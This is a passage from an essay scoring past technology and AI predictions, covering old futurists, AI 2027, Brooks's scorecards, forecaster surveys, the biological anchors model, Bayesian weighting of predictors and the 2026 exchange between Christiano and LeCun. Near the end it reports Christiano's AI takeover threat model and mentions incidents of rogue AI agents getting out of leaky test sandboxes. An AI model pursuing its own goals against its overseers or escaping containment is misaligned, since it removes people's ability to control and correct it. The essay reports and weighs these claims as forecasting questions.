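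Part of the gap exists because Kott and Perconti's set includes contradictory forecasts. One source predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would carry laser weapons, while two others predicted a laser on a combat aircraft that could destroy another aircraft. The set also contains opposite forecasts about electromagnetic guns. The physical group therefore could not have scored 100%, but removing two certain failures from the 43 forecasts only raises the average from 0.65 to about 0.68.

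Yegge and the Microsoft executives wrote almost entirely about computing, the easiest subject in both studies, while Dixon and Kaku wrote about nearly everything. This probably raised the insiders' scores, but it can't fully explain the difference, because Kurzweil also wrote mostly about information technology and did badly.

Longer-range forecasts also did worse. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared old forecasts on nine attributes and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones, even though the 30% rule allows longer forecasts a wider margin in years. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* quotes Fye and colleagues' conclusion that the long-term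 forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser doubts their method of simulating guesses. Yegge's predictions were for five to ten years ahead, and many of Kurzweil's were for twenty.

New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises the longer 2012 report by Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors. Forecasts that extended measured trends predicted dates better than forecasts based on opinion. This supports extrapolation, but neither study assigned methods to forecasters at random. Forecasters extrapolate mainly where good measurements exist, and such subjects may be easier to predict by any method.

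Another problem is that Luu knew the outcomes when he judged the reasoning. A bold argument looks insightful or careless depending on whether its prediction came true. A fairer test would have judges rate the reasoning in obscure old forecasts before learning the results. Tetlock and colleagues come closest, because their forecasters gave probabilities in advance and everyone in a group answered the same questions.

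### Feasibility, timing and social effects

*Futurism’s Track Record* rated futurists well on feasibility, less well on dates and badly on social effects, including which products will sell.

The military forecasts support the first part. They scored 0.76 by Kott and Perconti's standard, a working prototype anywhere by 2020, which is close to a pure test of feasibility. The 30% rule tests timing, and only 14% of the long-range forecasts that Fye and colleagues assessed passed it. The difference between these results greatly exaggerates how much harder timing is to predict, because the two sets of forecasts were made by different people about different subjects.

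It is less clear that forecasters usually predict dates that are too early. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time needed as often as they underestimated it. In Mullins's tests, 19 of the 58 predicted events had happened, typically six years earlier than forecast. The other 39 were late or may never happen, so leaving them out makes the experts look much more cautious than they were. Popular futurists such as Kurzweil and Heinlein were too early on most of the dates they missed.

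Arb's data on the three novelists fit the claim about social effects. Together, the novelists were right 51% of the time about technology alone and 35% of the time when a prediction also involved the economy or culture. Kaempffert's household predictions show how hard it is to foresee what people will buy, since most were feasible but only two of the sixteen were hits.

Some social forecasts did well, however. Simon was right about unemployment, and the automation commission was right about working hours. Kott and Perconti also describe a 1981 study in which a panel predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts were correct. Random guessing would get at least 13 right only about one time in twenty.

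Simon and the commission expected existing patterns to continue, and half of the mental health forecasts were that something would not happen. Asimov's prediction of enforced leisure and Clarke's of vanishing cities required millions of people to change how they lived because a machine made it possible. Social effects seem hardest to predict when a futurist starts with the machine and assumes that people will reorganise their lives around it.

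## How have recent informal predictions about AI scored?

Simon was one of many people who predicted when machines would be as capable as humans. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 such dates that experts and non-experts had published since 1950. Gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common. The experts' most common prediction was 16 to 25 years from the time of writing, which accounted for 21 of their 62 predictions and 13 of the 33 from journalists and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Most of the dates had not yet arrived, so the paper showed only that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, not that experts added nothing on this question, as Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

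In a 2014 study of famous AI predictions, Armstrong and colleagues found that even careful readers would have trusted the wrong people. In 1955 four leading computing researchers proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where they thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, predicted that the field's early successes would stall. Dreyfus was right, although the workshop proposal looked more reliable at the time because the four researchers had built computers and had divided the problem sensibly.

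Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished steady work, which managers can schedule, from new insight that nobody can schedule. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which AI helped to prove in November 2026. Most predictions since 2018 concern nearer and narrower events than human-level AI, so graders can already check many of them.

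### Scenarios with dates

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI progress. Spicer extracted its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded them with Arb's marks in *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far*.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
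| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The bottom row here differs from Spicer's because his has an addition error, giving 8 partly right and 6 wrong. He also reports an average mark of 1.43 out of 2, but the yearly rows imply (19 × 2 + 9) ÷ 35 = 1.34. Either figure is far above the 0.82 he quotes for Asimov. The comparison is unfair, as Spicer says, because Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. Kokotajlo's share of correct predictions fell from 78% to 44% in two more years.

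Kokotajlo's best predictions were technical. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a reader pointed Spicer to a model trained that year with 3 × 10²⁵. He wrongly expected excitement about chatbots to fade in 2024 on the grounds that they had already won most of their users. He also expected "lots of new fabs" to relieve the chip shortage, but Spicer counted only three new factories that seemed able to make chips useful for AI. Spicer's impression was that Kokotajlo did better on technology than on society and was too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

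Spicer spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on his own judgement, and did not grade the sections on 2025 and 2026. When a reader asked Kokotajlo what he would change in those sections, he said mainly that he would put less emphasis on video games, both as a product and as a way to train AI.

In Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI systems automate programming, then AI research, and become superintelligent within about a year. Unlike Shell's planners, Kokotajlo and his colleagues said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

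They grade the scenario by its pace:

pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time reality took

In the AI 2027 scenario, leading companies were worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so by this simple reckoning progress ran at about a third of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which grew roughly as expected. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure, which gives each subject equal weight.

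The individual results varied widely:

- SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems: the authors expected a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, up from 72%.
- OSWorld, a test of using a computer: according to *Checking in on AI-2027*, a model came within three percentage points of the target about a month late.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's income times twelve): about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion.
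- The speed-up that AI gives to AI research: well behind, mainly because the authors had revised their estimate of the starting point downwards.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They had removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the new figure isn't fully comparable with the old one. They thought the section on early 2026, about automated coding, had been accurate, but the section on mid-2026 was less so, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story. Their largest numerical error was on public concern, which did not increase in the survey they used.

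*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside assessment, had reached a similar verdict in April, rating 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Only 14 (26%) were confirmed, though, and an "on track" prediction can still fail. The tracker also argued that dangers were arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them.

Then the research speed-up, which had been the weakest part of the forecast, went from behind the scenario to ahead of it within nine months. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect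 AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has fewer predictions to check. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) left that question open, along with his prediction of a formal US government project. The related live tally in *How did Leopold do?* (2026) lists three predictions as on track, including growing investment, and one as wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected freely available models to fall behind, but the best Chinese ones trail the frontier by only three to six months. He also expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The highest estimate in March was $60 billion.

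### A sceptic's dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made a set of predictions in January 2018 to correct what he saw as hype. Most of them say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they come true if progress is slow, much like Caplan's bets against dramatic change. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that his predictions had held up pretty well, but that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

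Brooks deserves credit for one difficult prediction. In 2018 he expected the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and said that researchers were already working on it. ChatGPT made large language models the next big thing in 2023, and their key paper had appeared in 2017. But language models are deep neural networks, so on a strict reading his prediction was a near miss.

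His grading of driverless taxis is harder to accept. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He put the prediction in a special category, "hemming and hawing", because Waymo's staff remotely instruct cars that get stuck.

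Waymo's remote staff do matter. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars sent them requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, and the backlog helped to block busy junctions. Brooks's prediction was still wrong, because passengers ride in cars with nobody at the wheel, which is what most readers in 2018 would have understood by "driverless". Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, does accept remotely assisted taxis when judging another prediction, that 50 of the 100 largest cities would not have them before 2028. Accepting them did not hurt that prediction, because Waymo expected to be in ten cities by the end of 2026.

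Brooks can also be too hard on himself. He had expected that by 2025 companies would offer an AI that remembers long conversations and doesn't repeat itself. In 2026 he called this too optimistic, because language models have no lasting memory beyond the text they are given. But ChatGPT could already draw on a user's earlier conversations in 2025, so a lenient grader would count the prediction as correct. In both cases he gave a system less credit for what it could do because of how it worked.

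Even Brooks expected too much of robots. He had hoped that by about 2025 a laboratory robot could carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door, but he has seen nothing close. Executives did much worse on self-driving cars. Brooks keeps a list of twenty of their predictions, mostly from 2017, of which 18 were due by the end of 2025. By his count, none has come true.

### One year ahead

The State of AI Report makes forecasts with a deadline of about a year and got 48% of them fully right. Counting partial hits as half, it did best on what AI companies and their customers would do (75%), followed by research (63%). It scored 38% on both investment and geopolitics, but made only four forecasts on each. It often predicted mergers that never closed.

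The forecasters blame timing for many of the misses. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this happened later. They admit that readers should be suspicious of the partial hits they award themselves. This matters most for the 2025 forecasts, half of which were partial hits. That year's score is 20% counting only full hits and 45% with half credit for partial ones. They also choose events that usually don't happen, so even a score of 48% may reflect skill.

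Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, collected bolder claims from social media and interviews. She judged one of the 12 claims about 2025 correct, one partly correct, and ten false, or mostly or probably false. Nine of those ten expected too much of AI. The tenth was her own prediction that AI would still be unable to solve a certain word puzzle, or something close to it. Taylor warned that people who publish striking near-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress.

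Some of the failed predictions came closer to being true within a year of their deadlines. One person predicted that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many disciplines, by the end of 2025. The best score then was about 37%, but Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in November 2026. Another person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than a year after the deadline. The claim that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six months of improvement has not come close to being true.

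The most famous of the 12 claims came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor judged this false "in the relevant sense" by September, and argued that the number of lines was the wrong measure. According to an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that the company's staff contributed in September 2026, eighteen months after Amodei's prediction.

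If he meant all programmers, the prediction was wrong. If he meant Anthropic, it had come true by September 2026, but the filing doesn't show when the share first passed 90%. A high share of the code also doesn't mean an equal share of the work. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary even more. In METR's first trial, experienced developers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. A later METR study found that developers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast.

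### Groups of forecasters

Individual claims attract attention partly because they are extreme, so surveys that put the same questions to many people are a useful comparison. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

| Question | When they answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
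|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
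| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for mathematics and programming were slightly easier than they look. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench score to about 72%, so later respondents had already seen much of the year's progress. The forecasters also started from an outdated revenue figure. Actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but tripling that would still have given only $19.2 billion.

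Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so they were not typical of the public. Those who expected such machines sooner did no better or worse on the 2025 questions than those who expected them later. The group gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk of AI helping people make biological or similar weapons, which it did.

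Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third of the 421 but made a similar error on revenue. She had predicted about $17 billion, according to her review on Planned Obsolescence. She overestimated every test score except the one on FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before OpenAI's announcement.

Cotra listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably would not, and expected to be right on four in each group. She checked the predictions that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026). One task she thought AI would probably manage was playing a video game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old, and in June an Anthropic model finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours. One task she thought it probably would not manage was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical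 computer science. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades.

People with excellent records on other subjects did worse on AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, who had been the most accurate participants in earlier contests, mainly about geopolitics. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Two AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and three about test scores, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave 24.6%.

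Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same ranking over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, readers should have expected it in six to eighteen. Amodei's prediction fits the upper limit of that range, at least within Anthropic.

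### Where predictors expected too much or too little

Todd and Taylor used different methods, which may be why their findings seem to conflict. She graded individual claims with deadlines in 2025 and found that most predictors had overestimated AI, whereas he compared whole groups of forecasters after a year in which progress had sped up. The table lists the predictions in order of their longest horizon.

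| Horizon | Predictions | Result | Expected too much | Expected too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | Amodei, 2025 | Miss, or late for Anthropic alone | AI's share of all code | |
| 1 year | Survey of 421 people, for 2025 | Medians close on three of five tests | Programming test, public concern | Hacking test, revenue, weapons risk |
| 1 year | State of AI Report, 2018 to 2025 | 33 of 69 right | Mergers, speed of spending | Investment in humanoid robots |
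| Up to 16 months | *AI 2027*, as graded in August 2026 | 70% to 90% of predicted pace | Programming test, Chinese policy, public concern | Revenue |
| Up to 2 years | Claims about 2025 in Taylor's collection | 1 of 12 right | Autonomy, job losses, test scores | One word puzzle |
| 2 years | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 3 on track, 1 wrong, others open | Revenue | Freely available models |
| 1 to 3 years | Kokotajlo, 2021 | 19 of 35 right | New chip factories | AI's abilities, demand for chatbots |
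| 3 years | Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | 9.7% and 24.6% average probability for what happened | | Test scores, mathematics |
| Up to 8 years | Executives on self-driving, mostly 2017 | 0 of 18 right | Self-driving cars | |
| Up to 14 years | Brooks, 2018 | Mostly right by his own count | Robots that deliver parcels | Driverless taxis |

Predictors' most consistent error was overestimating the world's response to AI. They expected people to ride in self-driving cars and employers to replace office workers too early, and they overestimated how worried voters would be.

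Forecasts of AI test scores varied by forecaster and date. Superforecasters in 2022 were much too low, the 421 people in the survey were close, and the enthusiasts in Taylor's collection were too high. Forecasts about mathematics were more consistently too low. Almost everyone who gave probabilities in 2022 underestimated the results, and even Cotra, one of the best forecasters in the survey, did not expect those of late 2026.

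Most people who forecast AI's 2025 revenue a year ahead were too low by almost half, and *AI 2027* was slightly too low. Aschenbrenner's forecast for mid-2026 was too high, so the usual claim that forecasters underestimate AI's revenue rests mainly on one exceptional year. That year also complicates the idea that AI spreads slowly, because customers paid for AI much sooner than the survey's forecasters expected, though it changed jobs and politics more slowly than enthusiasts predicted.

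A few predictors in Taylor's collection also overestimated how much AI would do whole jobs without supervision. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this may be changing inside the AI companies, but nothing comparable has happened to employment in general.

The prediction about public concern over AI may turn out to be another error of timing. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead suspected that they had chosen a poor measure. Their survey showed no change from a year earlier, yet AI seemed much more prominent. Three months later, the law firm WilmerHale described AI as a newly prominent issue in the American midterm elections.

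## How much weight does an informal AI prediction deserve?

The most important AI predictions are about systems that outperform people at nearly everything, and most of them concern dates that have not arrived. Readers have to judge these predictions on indirect evidence, such as the record of earlier futurists.

### Karnofsky, Luu and the biological anchors

Karnofsky looked into the track record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common objection was that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. He replied that the three got a third to a half of their long-range predictions right, even though they guessed casually, gave no probabilities and offered little reasoning.

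People who forecast AI put in far more work than the novelists did. They survey hundreds of researchers, and staff at Open Philanthropy spent thousands of hours on reports that weigh arguments and counterarguments. These staff have generally practised calibration and state their uncertainty in numbers. Karnofsky therefore expects them to do better. But even if forecasts of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) are only as good as Asimov's, or as bad as Heinlein's, he thinks people should take the possibility seriously.

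Luu rejects both halves of this argument. He disputes the old scores and thinks today's forecasters have copied the outward habits of good forecasters, such as stating probabilities, without the knowledge that makes those habits useful. The result of a calculation is still a guess if it depends on a guessed input.

His example is the "biological anchors" report, which Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Her method had three steps:

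1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra averaged several comparisons with nature. Some started from the human brain, and one from all the animal brains in evolutionary history, which gave 10⁴⁵ arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had needed about 10²³.
2. Forecast how much computing a dollar will buy, how much developers will spend, and how far better methods will reduce the computation needed.
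3. Find the year in which developers can afford enough.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Luu concentrated on the price of computing. The model would give a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computing never got cheaper, and 88% if it became free and unlimited. Cotra expected about a million-fold improvement, and Luu objected that this estimate did not come from an expert on chips. He wrote that stating an intuition of 80% would at least be honest about the uncertainty. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* is milder. It describes the report as a big step towards modelling AI progress, but says its arguments shouldn't reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

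The best defense of Karnofsky is that an explicit model lets readers see where the guesses are, replace a bad input, and run the model again, which they can't do with an intuition. Cotra had admitted which input she had researched least. The price of computing also matters less than Luu's range suggests. It has to change by a factor of ten million to move the result from 34% to 78%, or about six percentage points for each factor of ten.

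Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how John Crox compared the inputs to Cotra's model with measurements in 2025. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computing, the input Luu distrusted, but badly wrong about methods. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured rate was about 200%. Her main source was a study of an image-recognition task, in which the computation needed had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She adjusted this down because she thought a narrow task would exaggerate progress. Later research showed that progress is slower on easy tasks than on hard ones, so she should have adjusted it up.

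Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing (computation adjusted for better methods) grew 10.7-fold a year when the forecast was 3.6-fold. Suppose developers have to close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude:

- At 3.6-fold a year, it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years.
- At 10.7-fold a year, it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years.

When Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

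Luu was right that one poorly researched number could control the result, but he picked the wrong number, and the actual error had made AI look further away, not closer. Nobody can score Cotra's 2052 date yet, because 2030 is also only a forecast. Her range of likely dates already looks too narrow, because she gave at most a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely.

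### Are AI researchers like the old futurists?

AI researchers know their subject much better than Dixon or Kaku knew most of theirs. In that respect they are closer to the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study, who forecast well 25 years ahead. But Simon and Hinton were also leading AI researchers. Simon was still wrong about when machines would be able to do any human job, and Hinton was wrong to advise against training more radiologists.

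Many of the boldest AI predictions of 2026 concern the next one to three years, not the next 50. The shorter horizon makes them easier to get right, but less than it might, because predicting that the largest event in history will happen within three years is harder than predicting a test score.

The biggest improvement is that forecasters now get feedback sooner. Asimov died 22 years before his predictions could be checked, while Kokotajlo and Cotra can check theirs within months and publish the results. This helps them improve their judgement about test scores, revenue and research speed. It does little to help them judge whether a very capable AI would obey people, because they have no results on that yet.

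AI companies have a stronger commercial interest in their predictions than popular futurists, who sold books and talks, because they sell the technology they make predictions about and need investors to believe in it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

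Finally, Karnofsky chose his three writers for their fiction, but the public pays attention to AI predictors for other reasons. Kokotajlo is well known partly because his 2021 scenario did well, and others because their claims are frightening. Famous hits can therefore still make predictors seem more reliable than they are.

### What a predictor's word is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the chance of an event with the word of somebody who predicts it. Let p be the chance you gave the event beforehand. Let t be the true-alarm rate, the share of events that happen which the predictor announces in advance. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of events that don't happen which the predictor announces anyway. After the announcement, the chance is

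P = p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose three predictors each considered 1,000 possible events and predicted that some of them would happen. Each now predicts an event that you had given a 1% chance.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that happened, out of 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Events announced | 100 | 20 | 400 |
| Announced events that happened | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 50% | 50% |
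| True-alarm rate | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% | 200 ÷ 400 = 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 90 ÷ 980 = 9.2% | 10 ÷ 980 = 1.0% | 200 ÷ 600 = 33% |
| Your 1% becomes | 5.2% | 33% | 1.5% |

For Anna, the calculation is 0.01 × 0.5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.092) = 0.052. Her prediction raises the chance of the event from 1% to about 5%, so it probably still won't happen. Ben has the same true-alarm rate but far fewer false alarms, so his prediction raises the chance to a third.

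Carla has the same hit rate as Ben, but her predictions are almost no evidence, because she chose among events that happened 40% of the time anyway and got only half right. Anna's 10% record on long shots is better evidence than Carla's 50% record on much likelier events. We therefore can't judge how much to trust a futurist from Karnofsky's and Luu's percentages unless we also know how likely the predicted events were and how many others the futurist considered. Difficulty ratings are a rough substitute for the likelihood, but nobody recorded the events that Asimov or Kurzweil considered but left out.

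Agreement between predictors matters only if they reached their views separately. If a second person with Anna's record announces the same event, the chance that it happens rises from 5.2% to 23%, but it stays at 5.2% if that person is only repeating Anna's report. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in AI safety and two related communities have come to believe that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence. They read and cite each other, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred strangers.

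### Two statements from 2026

Readers rarely know a real predictor's true-alarm and false-alarm rates, but they can ask five questions instead. Does the prediction have a date? What would refute it? What mechanism would bring it about? How accurate were the predictor's earlier predictions? What does the predictor gain by making this one?

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models from human feedback, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the American military. A month earlier, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had told an audience in Seoul that AI taking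 over the world was only science fiction (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: “AI rule over humanity is science fiction”*).

Christiano's prediction covers a period ending in November 2029. In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) a week after the first lecture, he also put the risk for the next year nearer 10% than 1%. LeCun gave no date. His remark that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity applies only to the present, and Christiano could accept it. His other claim, that a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and dominate people, applies to the whole future, so it is much bolder than it sounds.

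One year without a takeover would hardly test Christiano's 10% forecast. If you trusted him and a rival who says 0.1% equally, that year should lower your trust in Christiano only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) = 47%. He told the Toronto audience that the three-year risk would be "something like a coin flip" if developers went as fast as possible. Three years at full speed without a takeover would lower your trust in him to about a third, but if governments slowed AI down, that forecast would go untested. His estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, unless developers slow down, would be somewhat easier to test. Only a takeover could directly refute LeCun's forecast.

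Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research until its makers can no longer control what they are building. He thinks they will find it hard to pause because rivals could steal their models and methods in the meantime. As evidence, he cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and recent intrusions into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The final step of his argument, that a very capable AI would work against people and win, is the least tested.

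LeCun reasons that AI improves gradually in many fields and that developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. Gradual progress would give people time to react, but they could still lose control slowly. Christiano long expected a fairly gradual take-off that people would make safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), but he is now alarmed. LeCun blames recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test them (Constantin, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, 2026). If he is right, the agents may not have been malicious, but companies still failed to contain them.

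Nobody seems to have systematically scored Christiano's or LeCun's predictions. In 2022 Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two systems achieved one by then. The same year LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Both men underestimated AI in these cases, though one example each is too few to judge their overall accuracy. The error is more of a problem for LeCun because his reassurance about AI partly depends on its limits.

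**Incentive.** Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which would not help OpenAI's sales. But he also heads an organisation that works on AI risk, and public alarm may bring it money and influence. In June 2026, LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own company (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). He says robots need a completely new kind of AI system, so he gains if investors think today's language models are limited.

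An incentive to make a prediction can raise the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't make the prediction false. If someone would say the same thing whether or not it was true, t equals f and your 1% stays at 1%. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer who calls superintelligence a science-fiction term, said that young employees who resign from AI companies with a warning get attention and already have their stock options (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He may be right about some of them, but that is a reason to give their word less weight, not to ignore their arguments.

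Christiano's statement does better on the date and the mechanism, and it goes against the interest of the company he helps oversee. That makes his reasons worth checking, but it doesn't justify accepting his 10% estimate, because there is no record of how often things he calls 10% likely happen.

### Why a catastrophe can have no track record

The end of human control has never happened, so every prediction of it has failed so far. No forecaster can build up a record of predicting it correctly, because if it did happen, probably nobody would be free to score the predictions. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, recalls that Wulfstan, the Archbishop of York, preached in 1014 that the world was nearing its end. His sermon shows that people are prone to such fears, which is a reason for a low starting estimate. But Wulfstan expected divine punishment for sin, so his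 mistake is not evidence about whether people can control a machine.

Williams also starts from a low estimate, on the grounds that the predicted change would be the largest and fastest in history. How low is hard to say. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for events that have never happened: after n years without one, the chance of one in the next year is 1 ÷ (n + 2). The answer depends on which years count:

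| Years counted | n | Chance next year |
|---|---|---|
| Human existence | About 300,000 | 0.0003% |
| Electronic computers | About 80 | 1.2% |
| AI agents acting online | About 3 | 20% |

The rule assumes that we know nothing else about the event, so none of these figures is a serious estimate. They show that an event that has never happened could still have almost any small probability, and some that are not small. The rule never gives zero, which would be a strange starting point anyway, because under Bayes' rule a prior probability of 0 stays 0 whatever the evidence. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports an attitude. If that zero were a probability, no evidence could change LeCun's mind.

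Some sceptics argue that the prediction is empty because nobody can explain how to build a machine smarter than people. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls claims that this is likely by 2030 "completely baseless" for that reason. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that her reasoning would rule out every new technology, since nobody can give full instructions for an invention before it exists. In 2025, for example, nobody could have listed the steps of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a proof arrived the next year.

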